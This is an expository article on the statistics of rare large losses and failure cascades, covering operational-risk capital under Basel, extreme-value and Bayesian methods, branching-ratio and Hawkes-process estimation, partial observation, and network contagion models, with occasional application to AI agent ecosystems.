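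Cirillo and Taleb object that no loss is infinite, because a bank cannot lose more than it is worth. They fit the tail as if it had no limit, then use a transformation to impose one, such as 100 billion. This makes the mean finite, and the result is not very sensitive to the limit chosen. For corporate finance, halving the limit to 50 billion hardly changes the 99th percentile loss and lowers the average loss beyond it by 13 percent.

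The same argument applies to cascades, which cannot exceed the number of units in the system. But a finite mean can still be nearly impossible to estimate by averaging. In one test by Cirillo and Taleb, losses follow a power law with α = 0.8 between 100 and 100 million. The true mean is 5,940, but the average of a sample of 1,000 losses was 3,516. About 64 percent of the mean comes from losses above 1 million, and only one loss in 1,600 is that large. Most samples of 1,000 contain one such loss or none. Their method uses the estimated tail and the known limit to estimate the mean much more accurately, but it depends on the power law continuing into the range where the sample has almost no losses.

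### How many years of data the Basel standard would need

Shevchenko and Peters calculated how much data is needed to estimate the 99.9 percent loss directly, without assuming a particular distribution. They count an estimate as accurate to 10 percent when two standard errors equal 10 percent of the true value. For the lognormal distribution above, it takes 140,986 losses to estimate the size that one individual loss in 1,000 exceeds with that accuracy. With 1,000 losses, two standard errors are larger than the true value.

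The standard concerned the total loss in a year, which is more demanding. At a bank with ten losses a year, the worst year in 1,000 usually contains a loss of a size that occurs once in 10,000 losses. Estimating that size to the same accuracy takes about a million losses, or 100,000 years of data. *Fast, Accurate, Straightforward Extreme Quantiles of Compound Loss Distributions* (2016) cites an earlier estimate of 50,000 to 100,000 years and adds that such figures also assume losses are independent and come from an unchanging distribution.

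An analyst who knows the form of the distribution needs far less data. If the losses are known to be lognormal, fitting the two parameters to about 13,000 losses estimates the once-in-10,000 loss to within 10 percent. Collecting that many would still take 1,300 years at ten losses a year, though a large bank that records hundreds a year could do it within decades. Most of the reduction in data comes from assuming that the largest losses follow the same curve as the ordinary ones.

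Ames and colleagues fitted a lognormal distribution to actual losses in one category at a US bank. Many different pairs of parameters fitted almost equally well, but they implied required capital of 500 million, 1 billion or 5 billion dollars. A more flexible distribution does not solve the problem. Larsen found that the number of losses needed for a stable result differed greatly between distributions, and that the most flexible one gave much less stable results.

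Banks also tried to enlarge the sample by sharing data. One consortium, ORX, had collected records of about 350,000 losses from 65 firms by 2015. It removed details that could identify a bank, so members could rarely tell whether a large loss elsewhere was relevant to them. Ames and colleagues describe how penalties for rigging Libor, a benchmark interest rate, could largely determine the capital required of banks that had no part in setting the rate.

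In *Challenges and pitfalls in measuring operational risk from loss data*, Cope, Mignola and colleagues examined whether banks could meet the 99.9 percent standard with the available internal and external data. They judged many of the problems "insurmountable" and proposed changing the regulations.

### Why the Basel Committee withdrew the models

In March 2016, the Basel Committee proposed replacing the internal models with a single formula, which depended mainly on a bank's income and, for all but small banks, on its average losses over ten years. It finalised a revised version in 2017. Mignola, Ugoccioni and Cope (2016), in *Comments on the BCBS proposal for a New Standardized Approach*, give the proposal's aims as a simpler calculation and better comparability between banks, while keeping some sensitivity to risk. Banks are hard to compare if the same data can justify either 500 million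 or 5 billion dollars of capital, because two similar banks can easily arrive at very different figures and supervisors cannot tell which is right. Still, these aims do not amount to a claim that nobody can estimate the tail.

The three critics had all been among those who called the problems insurmountable, yet they preferred the internal models to the new formula. Under the formula, required capital could differ by at most 50 percent between two banks of similar size, even if one had only small losses and the other had very large ones, whereas under a model of the earlier type it could differ more than thirtyfold. The critics also simulated banks with known loss distributions and found that capital generally varied more under the formula than under a fitted model. Peters, Shevchenko and Hassani (2016), in *Should the advanced measurement approach be replaced with the standardized measurement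 approach*, likewise wanted to keep the internal models and standardise how banks built them.

The criticism of the formula is convincing, because income is a crude measure of risk, but the simulations are weaker evidence for the models. Mignola and colleagues drew the losses from a lognormal distribution and then fitted a lognormal distribution to them, so the model always had the right form. A real bank cannot determine the form of the tail from its data.

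### Where the method works

Extreme-value methods do much better on daily market data. *The Estimation Risk in Extreme Systemic Risk Forecasts* (Hoga, 2023) uses them to estimate a bank's marginal expected shortfall, which is the average loss on its shares on a day when the banking sector suffers an extreme fall. The study covers eight large US banks over 5,283 trading days between 2001 and 2021. Each forecast used about 1,000 days of data and concerned a fall severe enough to occur on only one day in 1,000.

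The method has three steps:

1. A volatility model estimates how turbulent the market is each day. Dividing each return by that day's volatility makes calm and turbulent days comparable, which brings the data much closer to being independent and stationary.
2. For the 227 days with the worst adjusted falls in the sector, Hoga averages the bank's adjusted losses, counting any gains as zero.
3. The Hill estimator gives ξ for the bank's losses. Multiplying the average by 227^ξ extrapolates it from the worst 227 days in 1,000 to the worst one, and multiplying by the current volatility turns it into a forecast.

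In the simulations, Hoga sets ξ to 0.2, which corresponds to α = 5. At that value, the formula for the 95 percent interval gives a range from about 13 percent below the estimate to 15 percent above it. Intervals of this kind contained the true value in about 90 percent of simulated cases instead of the intended 95 percent, but they are precise enough to use.

The conditions are far better than in operational risk. The tail is much lighter, which the method requires because Hoga's proof assumes that ξ is below 0.5. Every estimate from Moscadelli's data was above that. The extrapolation is also short. A window of 1,000 days contains, on average, one day as bad as the one in the forecast, whereas operational risk models have to estimate a once-in-1,000-years loss from 15 years of bank data.

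Hoga's forecast describes what a bank's shareholders can expect to lose on a very bad day. A fall that happens on one trading day in 1,000 comes about once every four years, and many such days pass without any bank failing. Hoga chooses the probability of the fall as an input, so the method does not estimate how often a crisis happens. It also does not cover losses that build up over months, or what happens once banks begin to default on one another.

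Even estimates of a one-day loss are least precise in crises, when they matter most. Hoga's intervals were widest around 2008 and in March 2020, mainly because volatility was high. Danielsson, James and colleagues (2014), in *Model Risk of Risk Models*, compared six common ways of forecasting market losses, including one based on extreme-value theory. On average across US financial shares, the highest forecast of the 99 percent daily loss was 2.26 times the lowest. For the typical share, this ratio peaked at 7.62. The disagreement grew in crises and also affected estimates of marginal expected shortfall. Danielsson and colleagues suspect that it arises because crises almost never fall within the period used to fit the models, and because the models treat extreme events as coming from outside the market, when the behaviour of traders and banks helps to create them. A longer series of ordinary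 trading days would not solve either problem.

### Adding prior knowledge

Bayesian statistics offers a way to work with few observations. The analyst starts with a prior, a probability distribution for the parameter that reflects what they knew beforehand, and updates it with the data. Basel II encouraged something similar by requiring banks to combine their own losses with outside data and expert scenarios. In practice, much of the information about the tail came from the experts. According to the BIS's *Results from the 2008 Loss Data Collection Exercise for Operational Risk*, many banks had about twenty times as many scenarios above 10 million euros as actual losses of that size.

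A good prior can help. *Implementing Loss Distribution Approach for Operational Risk* (2009) simulates a bank that has 0.6 large losses a year on average. By chance, the first four years contain none, so an estimate from the bank's data alone would put the frequency at zero. Starting from a prior with a mean of 0.5, taken from other banks, avoids this mistake. After 15 years the bank has had ten losses, and its own data give a reasonable estimate of 0.67 a year.

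The shape of the tail is harder, because only exceedances are informative about it. Suppose that two analysts use gamma distributions as priors for α, a convenient choice because updating them takes only addition. If a prior has parameters a and b, then after k exceedances whose logarithms (relative to the threshold) add up to S, the new mean of α is

(a + k) / (b + S).

The prior therefore counts as much as *a* additional exceedances. Suppose both analysts set *a* to 20. One has studied operational losses and expects α to be about 1, and the other has studied stock returns and expects about 3. The estimate of α from their data alone is always 1.5.

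| Exceedances observed | Chance of exceeding 100 times the threshold, first analyst | Second analyst |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.6% | 0.003% |
| 3 | 1.3% | 0.006% |
| 20 | 0.6% | 0.03% |
| 1,000 | 0.11% | 0.10% |

The analysts' estimates still differ by a factor of more than 200 after three exceedances, and by a factor of more than 20 after 20. The data outweigh the priors only after hundreds of exceedances. Weaker priors would bring the estimates closer together but make each one very uncertain. With no prior information, three exceedances leave α anywhere between 0.3 and 3.6.

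A strong prior can still be sensible if there is good evidence for it. Ames and colleagues suggest that regulators could set the shape of the loss distribution from industry-wide data, leaving each bank to estimate only the scale. This would make capital much more stable. The accuracy of the result would depend on whether the industry's tail applies to the bank, which the bank has too few losses of its own to check.

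An agent ecosystem has no crises on record and no industry-wide tail whose shape a regulator could use. For losses of that size, the first row of the table applies, and the estimate is the prior. That prior could come from operational losses, stock returns, or the theory of branching processes, in which α is 0.5 when λ equals 1. With that value, 10 percent of exceedances would be more than 100 times the threshold, about six times the share the first analyst found. How suitable the value is depends on how close λ is to 1, which an analyst would have to estimate from how failures spread.

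## Estimating how strongly failures spread

Extreme-value methods discard all but the largest cascades. An analyst who instead estimates the branching ratio λ can use every recorded cascade, including the many that stop after a single failure. The analyst can then use λ to calculate the chance of a giant cascade. This works only if the model of how failures spread is correct, and the recorded cascades may not show whether it is.

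### From λ to the chance of a giant cascade

Suppose that each cascade starts with one failure, and that every failure causes a Poisson-distributed number of others with mean λ. Qi, Ju and Sun (2014), in *Estimating the Propagation of Interdependent Cascading Outages With Multi-Type Branching Processes*, give the usual reason for choosing the Poisson distribution. A failure in a large power grid could trigger any of a great many others, each with a very small probability and more or less independently. For λ up to 1, the total number of failures then follows the Borel distribution:

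P(n failures) = e^(−λn) (λn)^(n−1) / n!

At n = 1 this is e^(−λ), the chance that the first failure causes no others. For large n the formula is close to

n^(−1.5) e^(−cn) / (λ√(2π)), where c = λ − 1 − ln λ.

The factor n^(−1.5) is the power law that holds at λ = 1. The exponential factor cuts it off at sizes of around 1/c, which is about 43 failures for λ = 0.8, 190 for 0.9 and 770 for 0.95.

Estimating λ takes only two totals. If k cascades contain N failures between them, k of the failures started a cascade and other failures caused the remaining N − k. The maximum-likelihood estimate, meaning the value of λ that makes the observed sizes most probable, is the share of failures that another failure caused:

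λ̂ = (N − k)/N = 1 − k/N.

The estimate's standard error is approximately √(λ(1 − λ)/k). Epidemiologists use the same estimate for diseases that spread too weakly to cause an epidemic. *Inference of R0 and Transmission Heterogeneity from the Size Distribution* (Blumberg and Lloyd-Smith, 2013) shows that tracing every contact would give the same estimate as the outbreak sizes.

Suppose an analyst has 20 cascades with 200 failures in total. The estimate of λ is 0.9, with a standard error of about 0.067. The chance of a cascade with 1,000 failures or more depends heavily on where in that range λ lies:

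| λ | Chance of 1,000 failures or more |
|---|---|
| 0.8 | 6 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| 0.9 | 1 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 0.95 | 1.5 × 10⁻³ |

The chance is about one in 8 billion at one standard error below the estimate and about one in 200 at one standard error above it. The range is so wide because the formula multiplies c, which depends on λ, by the size of the cascade before taking the exponential.

Reducing the standard error to 0.01 would take about 900 cascades. The 95 percent interval for λ would then run from 0.88 to 0.92, and the chance of at least 1,000 failures would range from about 6 × 10⁻⁷ to 1 × 10⁻⁴. The ends of that range still differ by a factor of around 150, but estimating the chance by counting cascades that large would take far more data. At λ = 0.9, an analyst would have to observe a million cascades to expect ten of them.

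With only 20 cascades, the 95 percent interval also includes values of λ above 1, at which some cascades grow until they reach the limits of the system. The estimate must be below 1 because every recorded cascade has ended. But even if λ were 1.05, there would be a 14 percent chance that all 20 cascades died out.

Estimates that extrapolate less far require less data. *Finding a Zipf distribution and cascading propagation metric* (Dobson, 2018) analysed 6,687 cascades of line outages at a North American utility and modelled the number of stages in each, without assuming a constant λ. The probability of a given number of stages was proportional to that number raised to the power −3.02. Dobson calculates that 1,000 cascades are enough to estimate the chance of ten or more stages to within a factor of 1.5. About one cascade in 200 reaches ten stages, so a sample of 1,000 would include around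 five that do.

### When a few failures do most of the spreading

The Poisson model gives every failure the same capacity to cause others, but in many epidemics most patients infect nobody and a few infect many. Blumberg and Lloyd-Smith therefore use a negative binomial distribution, which has a second parameter, the dispersion r. The smaller r is, the more unevenly the disease spreads, and as r grows, the distribution approaches the Poisson. For monkeypox in what is now the Democratic Republic of Congo between 1980 and 1984, they estimate λ at 0.30 and r at 0.36.

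Uneven spread leaves the estimate of λ unchanged but raises its standard error to

√(λ(1 − λ)(1 + λ/r)/k).

If r were 0.36 in the example with 20 cascades, the error would be 0.125 instead of 0.067, and reducing it to 0.01 would take more than 3,000 cascades. The chance of 1,000 or more failures would also rise from 1 × 10⁻⁵ to about 6 × 10⁻⁴, even with λ still at 0.9. An analyst who knew λ exactly but wrongly assumed Poisson spread would therefore underestimate that chance by a factor of about 60.

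An analyst can also estimate r from cascade sizes, but less precisely. For the monkeypox data, the 95 percent interval runs from 0.14, which means extremely uneven spread, to 2.57, which is fairly close to the Poisson model.

### Sorting initial failures from caused ones

The estimate of λ depends on knowing which failures had an outside cause. The monkeypox data contain 209 cases in 125 clusters, and treating each cluster as one chain gives λ = 1 − 125/209 = 0.40. But investigators had found that in 19 of the clusters, animals had infected more than one person. Counting all 147 people infected by animals as starting points gives λ = 1 − 147/209 = 0.30. (*Branching Processes* gives the corresponding size distribution, called the Borel–Tanner distribution, for outbreaks that begin with several cases.)

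Engineers who study power grids usually have to group failures into cascades and stages by timing alone. In *Exploring Cascading Outages and Weather via Processing Historic Data*, Dobson, Carrington and colleagues (2017) count a new cascade whenever an hour passes without an outage, and a new stage within a cascade after a gap of more than a minute. From 14 years of data, they estimate that λ is 0.28 overall. It is 0.55 in cascades where the operators recorded a weather-related cause for at least one outage, and 0.13 in the rest.

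Part of this difference probably comes from independent outages rather than contagion. If a storm knocks out two distant lines 20 minutes apart, the method counts a cascade even if neither outage affected the other. Such coincidences are rare across the whole data set. An earlier analysis estimated that 4 to 6 percent of outages were independent but counted as part of a cascade. Dobson and his co-authors warn that the share may be much higher during bad weather, when independent outages come faster. The value of 0.55 therefore combines the storm's direct effect with any spread through the grid, in unknown proportions.

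### Hawkes processes

Many records have no clear gaps between cascades. Trades on a stock exchange, for example, arrive continuously. Analysts often fit such data with a Hawkes process, in which every event temporarily raises the rate of further events:

rate at time t = μ + λ × [h(t − t₁) + h(t − t₂) + …]

The background rate μ covers events with outside causes. The sum runs over all past events, at times t₁, t₂ and so on. The kernel h describes how an event's influence fades. Its total area is 1, so each event directly triggers λ others on average. If the background rate is constant and λ is below 1, λ is also the share of all events that earlier events triggered, which is four in five when λ = 0.8.

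A computer searches for the values of μ, λ and the kernel's parameters that make the observed event times most probable. The analyst does not need to know which event triggered which. Fitting a short record tends to underestimate λ, because some events in the record were triggered by events before it began.

Several research groups have applied the method to price changes in futures on the S&P 500 share index. Hardiman, Bercot and Bouchaud argued in 2013 that λ had been close to 1 for years, which would mean that almost all price changes were reactions to earlier ones. Physicists call a system with λ = 1 critical. In *Apparent criticality and calibration issues in the Hawkes self-excited point process model*, Filimonov and Sornette (2013) objected that the method would give a value near 1 even for data without any triggering.

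To show this, they generated artificial data in which no event affected any other. For each trading day from 1998 to 2012, they scattered events at random over the day at that day's actual average rate of price changes. They then joined the days into two-month series and fitted a Hawkes process with a constant background rate. The true λ was zero, but the estimates were around 1 for almost the entire period. Leaving out unusually short trading days lowered the estimates somewhat, but they stayed above 0.8.

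The number of price changes per day varied by a factor of two to five within a typical two-month window. A model with a constant background rate has to attribute the busy days to long chains of triggered reactions. Small changes in the background rate are enough to cause a large error. In another simulation, the true λ was 0.5 throughout, but the background rate differed by 40 percent between the two halves of the series, and the estimate was 0.9. When the difference was 60 percent, the estimate was 1.

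Filimonov and Sornette also applied residual analysis, the standard test of fit, which uses the fitted model to calculate how many events to expect in each interval between consecutive events. If the model is right, these numbers are independent and follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 1. The Hawkes process fitted to the artificial data passed this test, so an analyst can find strong contagion where there is none even when the model appears to fit.

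The way a system records events can cause a similar error. If an exchange sends its messages in one batch per second, and the analyst spreads the events of each batch at random over a single millisecond, the events appear to come in tight bursts. In a simulation of about seven independent events per second, this alone produced an estimate of 0.86.

### The reply, and what event times leave open

Hardiman and Bouchaud (2014), in *Branching ratio approximation for the self-exciting Hawkes process*, responded with a simpler estimate that does not require choosing a kernel. The analyst divides the record into windows of equal length and counts the events in each:

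λ̂ = 1 − √(mean count / variance of the count).

For independent events at a constant rate, the mean and the variance are equal and λ̂ is zero. Triggering makes events cluster, which raises the variance. The windows must be longer than the time over which events influence one another, or the estimate will be too low. On 2010 data for the same futures contracts, λ̂ kept rising towards 1 as the windows grew. Hardiman and Bouchaud concluded that the Hawkes model that best describes the market is critical. They stress that this holds only if a Hawkes process represents the market exactly, and consider it very plausible that the real dynamics are more complicated.

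The simpler estimate avoids errors from a badly chosen kernel, but a changing background rate can still bias it. Suppose events are independent and average 100 per day on half of all days and 300 on the other half. The daily count has a mean of 200 and a variance of 10,200, so λ̂ is 0.86 even though the true value is zero.

Filimonov and Sornette estimated λ at 0.7 to 0.8 for recent years, so their work does not show that λ is low in real markets. They used only periods of up to a few tens of minutes and treated slower changes as background, whereas Hardiman and Bouchaud count slow changes as the result of triggering. The two groups differ mainly in this assumption, and we cannot tell from event times which is right. If the background may vary in any way at all, it can account for every burst of events without any triggering, and λ is not identifiable.

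One solution is to measure the background separately. In *Quantification of Interdependent Emotion Dynamics in Online Interactions*, Luo, Sornette and Lera (2024) used a language model to label the emotions in 92,412 live chat messages from 397 YouTube videos, and in the videos' subtitles. The background rate in their Hawkes process rises and falls with the emotions in the subtitles, so a sad passage can lead to sad messages without any viewer influencing another. They estimate that other messages influenced viewers' emotions about four times as strongly as the video did. This is better evidence of contagion than a fit with a constant background, but subtitles leave out images and sound, so the estimate of contagion will tend to include shared reactions to either.

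### Seeing only part of a system

Few analysts can observe every unit, and the resulting error in the estimate of λ depends on which failures they miss. Suppose λ is 0.9 and routine monitoring has a 10 percent chance of detecting each failure. If the analyst correctly groups the detected failures into cascades but never finds the rest, the average recorded cascade has three failures and the estimate of λ is 0.67. If every detection instead leads to an investigation that uncovers the whole cascade, the average recorded cascade has 25 failures, because monitoring misses most small cascades entirely. The estimate is then 0.96. Blumberg and Lloyd-Smith find errors in both directions in their simulations, and consider the method fairly robust when surveillance detects at least 80 percent of cases.

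Choosing a case because it was large tends to inflate estimates of spread, as missing small cases does. *Assessing Measles Transmission in the United States Following a Large Outbreak* examines an outbreak that began at Disneyland in California. The study excludes transmission inside the park because an outbreak that attracts attention for its size will almost always make the disease look more contagious than it is. It estimates transmission from the later spread, after people infected at the park carried measles to other parts of the state.

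For continuous records, Wilting and Priesemann (2018), in *Inferring collective dynamical states from widely unobserved systems*, developed a correction that works without knowing how much of the system is visible. They assume that activity follows a simple rule:

expected activity in the next step = λ × current activity + outside input.

An analyst who sees the whole system can plot each step's activity against the previous step's, and the slope of the line through the points is λ. In a partial sample, chance variation in which units are visible weakens the relationship and makes the slope too small. In a simulated network with λ = 0.9, Wilting and Priesemann got an estimate of 0.312 from 10 percent of the units and 0.047 from 1 percent. A longer recording does not correct this error, because it comes from observing only some of the units.

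Their method, multistep regression, also compares activity two steps apart, three steps apart and so on. Partial sampling shrinks all of these slopes by the same unknown factor b:

slope over j steps = b × λ^j.

With 10 percent sampling, the first three slopes in the example would be about 0.312, 0.281 and 0.253. Each is 0.9 times the one before it, so the ratio gives λ even though every slope is wrong. In simulations, the method worked when only one unit out of 10,000 was visible.

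Wilting and Priesemann tested multistep regression on measles reports from Germany, which they expected to be nearly complete. Both it and the ordinary method gave an estimate of 0.88. When they deleted cases at random, the ordinary estimate fell and the multistep estimate stayed the same. On recordings of 50 neurons in a cat's visual cortex, the ordinary method gave 0.271 and multistep regression gave 0.984.

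The correction has several conditions:

- The visible activity must be proportional, on average, to the total, and the share that is visible must not change.
- Observing the system must not affect it.
- The system must be stationary, with constant λ and a constant average input.
- The record must be long enough to measure how the slopes decline.

Wilting and Priesemann screen for violations, for instance by rejecting a series if its slopes level off above zero. When the input changes, the method usually gives too high a value. In *Characterizing spreading dynamics of subsampled systems with non-stationary external input*, de Heuvel, Wilting and colleagues (2020) correct for this when the changes follow a repeating pattern. They split the record into repetitions, such as years for a seasonal disease, and subtract the average repetition from each one before applying multistep regression. This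 worked in simulations even when the pattern varied moderately between repetitions. It can remove a daily or yearly cycle in an agent ecosystem, but not a one-off shock, because there are no repetitions to average.

It also matters whether the observed units are chosen at random. Levina, Priesemann and Zierenberg (2022), in *Tackling the subsampling problem to infer collective properties from limited data*, compare random sampling with observing every unit in a limited area. In a standard model of avalanches, random sampling roughly preserves the shape of the size distribution. Observing a small area adds peaks at the number of visible units and its multiples, which the full system does not have. A company that logs only its own AI agents has this second kind of sample. Levina and colleagues conclude that the subsampling problem has no general solution yet.

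### Power laws without criticality

Some researchers look for a power law in cascade sizes instead of estimating λ, because a branching process produces one at λ = 1. Neuroscientists have argued on these grounds that the brain operates near a critical point. But many other mechanisms produce power laws.

Touboul and Destexhe (2017), in *Power-law statistics and universal scaling in the absence of criticality*, simulated a standard network model in which some neurons excite others and some inhibit them. They chose settings far from any transition between types of behaviour and confirmed that the network recovered from a disturbance within milliseconds, which a critical system would not do. The sizes and durations of its bursts of activity still followed power laws, with exponents of 1.42 and 2.11, close to the theoretical values of 1.5 and 2 for a critical system. Both fits were excellent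 according to statistical tests. Touboul and Destexhe then replaced the neurons with independent random units that did not interact, and found the same power laws.

One check did show a difference in how the average size of a burst grows with its duration. In a critical system, the exponents for size and duration determine this growth. Given the measured exponents, average size should have grown as duration to the power 2.64, but it grew as duration to the power 1.5. Testing several predictions of a theory together is therefore more informative than fitting one power law.

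Priesemann and Shriki (2018) show in *Can a time varying external drive give rise to apparent criticality* that independent units can produce an approximate power law if a shared influence makes their common rate vary slowly. They cannot produce a power law if the rate is constant. The approximate power law has a cutoff similar to those in typical experiments.

A simple mixture shows how this can happen. Suppose failure sizes always follow an exponential distribution, but its mean depends on conditions. The mean is 10 in 90 percent of cases, 100 in 9 percent and 1,000 in the remaining 1 percent.

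| Size | Actual chance of exceeding it | Power law with α = 1, fitted at size 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 42% | 42% |
| 100 | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| 1,000 | 0.37% | 0.42% |
| 10,000 | 0.00005% | 0.042% |

Up to a size of 1,000, an analyst could hardly distinguish this mixture from a power law with a tail index of 1. At 10,000, the power law overestimates the risk by a factor of about 900. It could also underestimate the risk if there were rarer conditions, with a mean of 10,000, that had not yet occurred.

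### Separating contagion from a common shock

Contagion and common shocks both produce failures that cluster in time, so an analyst can't distinguish them using only the dates of the failures. They require different remedies, since cutting links between units stops contagion but does nothing about a flaw that all the units share.

The most direct evidence is a record of which failure caused which. In the monkeypox investigation, field teams classified each patient as infected by an animal or by another person, but some cases remained ambiguous. A mother might have caught the disease from her sick child or from the same infected meat. Genetic data can help. *Estimating the reproduction number and transmission heterogeneity from the size distribution* extends the method of Blumberg and Lloyd-Smith to clusters of patients whose pathogens have identical genetic sequences. Patients who fall ill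 in the same place and week may turn out to have different strains, which rules out direct transmission between them. For AI agents, the closest equivalent would be logs that show which message or tool output each agent used before it failed.

Statistical methods can fill in missing causes, but only by making assumptions. Qi and colleagues model several kinds of failure in a power grid, such as line outages and disconnected customers. Nobody can observe how many failures of one kind caused those of another, so their algorithm starts with a guess at each branching ratio, divides each stage's failures among the possible causes in the previous stage, recalculates the ratios and repeats until they converge. It must assign every failure after the first stage to an earlier failure, so it cannot identify any that had causes outside the cascade.

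Timing is more useful when combined with the network's structure, because contagion needs time to cross a link and cannot pass between units that are not connected, even indirectly. In the 14 years of grid data, 8.4 percent of cascades began with two almost simultaneous outages, compared with at most 0.2 percent if lines failed independently. In 84 percent of these pairs, the outages were on the same line or on lines that meet at a substation, which would be true of only 3 percent of randomly chosen pairs. Dobson and his co-authors suspect that many of the pairs come from protective equipment that disconnects two lines for a single fault. When weather was involved, 26 percent of pairs were on lines that do not meet at a substation, compared with 11 percent otherwise, as one would expect if storms strike separate parts of a grid at once.

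Interventions provide stronger evidence because contagion and a shared flaw predict different results. If each failure directly causes an average of λ = 0.9 others, blocking a randomly chosen half of all links lowers λ to 0.45 and the mean cascade size from 10 to 1.8. If a shared flaw caused the failures, blocking links doesn't change how many units fail. An operator can also introduce a harmless fault in one unit and count how many others react. Similar experiments sometimes happen by chance, as when visitors to Disneyland took measles home to communities across California.

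An experiment measures λ only under the conditions in which it takes place, and a common shock can strengthen contagion. For example, a storm can bring down several power lines independently and leave the others carrying more current, so that each further outage is more likely to cause another. A test in calm weather would miss this increase in λ, on which the largest cascades may depend.

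## Whether small cascades tell us about large ones

Dobson and Carreras analysed line outages from a North American utility that recorded more than 5,000 cascades in ten years, most of which stopped after one or two outages. Using such a record to estimate the chance of a systemic crisis requires assuming that the same mechanism, with the same parameters, produces both small and large cascades.

Even if small cascades do tell us about large ones, a good estimate may still take a great many cascades, because the tail is so sensitive to λ. If they don't, no number of small cascades will be enough.

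### Two peaks in the size distribution

*Explicit size distributions of failure cascades redefine systemic risk on finite networks* (Burkholz, Herrmann and Schweitzer, 2018) derives exact formulas for the probability of every possible cascade size in complete networks, where every unit is linked to every other, and in stars, where every other unit is linked only to a central one. Each unit has a threshold drawn at random from a bell curve, and fails once the share of its neighbours that have failed reaches that threshold. Units with a threshold below zero fail first and start the cascade.

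In a complete network of 50 units with a mean threshold of 0.5, cascade sizes cluster around a single value if the thresholds differ widely. If the thresholds are more alike, the distribution splits into two peaks, one for small cascades and one for cascades that destroy most of the system. The average size can then lie between the peaks, at a value that rarely occurs.

This happens because the branching ratio depends on how many units have already failed. Take a very large complete network in which the thresholds have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.3. At the start, each failure causes only about 0.33 more, because few thresholds are near zero. This number passes 1 once 27 percent of the units have failed and reaches 1.33 at 50 percent. Without an outside shock, the cascade stops at 8 percent. The table shows what happens if a shock also disables some units at random.

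| Units disabled by the shock | Final share of failed units |
|---|---|
| none | 8% |
| 3% | 14% |
| 5% | 20% |
| 6% | 25% |
| 7% | 93% |

An analyst who saw only the first four rows would probably predict about 30 percent for the fifth. *Threshold driven contagion on weighted networks* describes the same pattern over time, in a model where failures accumulate steadily until they reach a critical density and then spread rapidly through the whole network.

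A small network can tip without any outside shock because the thresholds are random. In the example, tipping requires the share of units with low thresholds to exceed its expected value by about 5 percentage points. With 50 units, the standard deviation of that share is about 6 points, so tipping is common. With 10,000 units, it is 0.4 points, so tipping by chance is practically impossible.

Burkholz and colleagues found two peaks in complete networks of up to 10 million units, and concluded that nearly all real systems are small enough for the effect to matter. But they ran those simulations with a standard deviation of 0.4, which is almost exactly the value at which a very large network changes from two stable outcomes to one (1/√(2π), or about 0.399). Chance variation matters most at that point, so other complete networks of that size should be more predictable.

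In a star network of any size, the distribution of cascade sizes has two peaks. With the thresholds from the example, about 5 percent of the outer units fail if the centre survives. If the centre fails, every outer unit loses its only neighbour, and about 95 percent fail. The centre fails in about 7 percent of cases, so an analyst who observes 20 cascades has a one-in-four chance of seeing only small ones. Under a different rule, in which a failed unit divides a fixed load among its neighbours, each outer unit receives very little from the centre, and Burkholz and colleagues find only one peak.

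Real networks are rarely complete graphs or perfect stars, but many have hubs. Burkholz (2018), in *Efficient message passing for cascade size distributions on finite trees*, simulated cascades on a network of 4,475 owners and companies. The average was about two links, but one node had 552. Under the threshold rule, the distribution of cascade sizes had several peaks, which corresponded roughly to how many hubs failed, even though the parameters were not near any critical value. When each failure spread to each neighbour independently with a fixed probability, the distribution had only one peak at the parameters tested.

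Hubs are not essential either. *Predicting the cascading dynamics in complex networks via the bimodal failure size* (2022) examines a model in which failed units shift their load to others, and finds two peaks in the distribution of cascade sizes in three standard types of network, including random ones. Cascades of sizes between the peaks are rare. The second peak disappears when the average number of links per unit is very low or very high.

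### Stable under small shocks

More links can make small cascades rarer and large ones worse. In *A simple model of global cascades on random networks*, Watts (2002) disabled one unit at a time in random networks where a unit fails once a set share of its neighbours have failed. If that share is 18 percent, one failure brings down a neighbour with five links but not one with six. In a dense network, most units have too many links for a single failure to bring them down, so most cascades stop almost at once. But if the few vulnerable units form a connected cluster and a shock hits it, the whole cluster fails, which leaves sturdier units with enough failed neighbours to fail too.

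Watts ran 1,000 trials on one network of 1,000 units with an average of 6.14 links each. One cascade spread through the entire system, and all the others were tiny. Watts notes that such a system would generally be indistinguishable from a highly stable one, and that the shock that brings it down looks like any other shock.

Financial links that contain small losses can spread large ones. Suppose a failed bank's losses fall equally on its creditors, each of which can absorb a loss of 1. If the loss is 10, 20 creditors would lose 0.5 each and survive, while two creditors would lose 5 each and fail. If the loss is 100, all 20 creditors would fail, compared with only two under the other arrangement. An analyst who compared the arrangements using only small losses would choose the one with 20 creditors, which leads to more failures in a crisis.

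Acemoglu, Ozdaglar and Tahbaz-Salehi (2011) show that this reversal occurs in a model of a whole banking network. Dense links stabilise the network when shocks are few and small, but spread the damage when shocks are larger. Similarly, Gai and Kapadia (2010) use their model in *Contagion in financial networks* to suggest why the financial system's resilience to fairly large shocks before 2007 was not a reliable sign that it would withstand the next one.

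### The one day in a thousand

In all these models, the units follow the same rule throughout. Danielsson, an economist at the London School of Economics, argues that banks change their behaviour in a crisis. They borrow and lend to make a profit on perhaps 999 days in a thousand, but on the remaining day they try to survive and will accept heavy losses to do so. They stop lending, hoard cash and sell assets, which deprives other banks of cash and pushes prices down. Danielsson considers this the main source of economic damage in a crisis. One day in a thousand is a rough figure, which implies an acute phase of about 11 trading days if there is one crisis every 43 years.

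Suppose λ is 0.3 on ordinary days and 1.2 on the crisis day. An analyst who uses only ordinary days will correctly estimate 0.3 for those days and conclude that a cascade through nearly a third of a very large system is practically impossible. But an initial failure on the crisis day has a 31 percent chance of causing such a cascade, so a failure on a randomly chosen day has about a 3 in 10,000 chance. The analyst would have the same data and reach the same answer if λ on the crisis day were 0.5 or 2, because the answer depends entirely on the assumption that λ stays at 0.3.

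In a 2024 VoxEU column, *When risk models hallucinate*, Danielsson uses the term "model hallucination" for models that have to forecast the likelihood of extreme events without having been trained on any. He says the problem is surprisingly common in financial regulation, pension funds and reinsurance. Standard measures of market risk do not avoid it, because they concern losses on the worst day in 100 or in 40, and most such days are still ordinary.

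Regulation can make the change in behaviour more abrupt. Danielsson argues that if all banks measure risk and respond to it as regulators prescribe, they will all sell after the same shock. Technology may also make the change faster. Danielsson and Uthemann (2024) expect AI to make future crises more intense because it can respond so quickly, although they think it could also stabilise markets in some conditions. Stress that once took days or weeks to build up might take minutes or hours, so even a modeller with data from earlier crises could overestimate how long the authorities have to respond.

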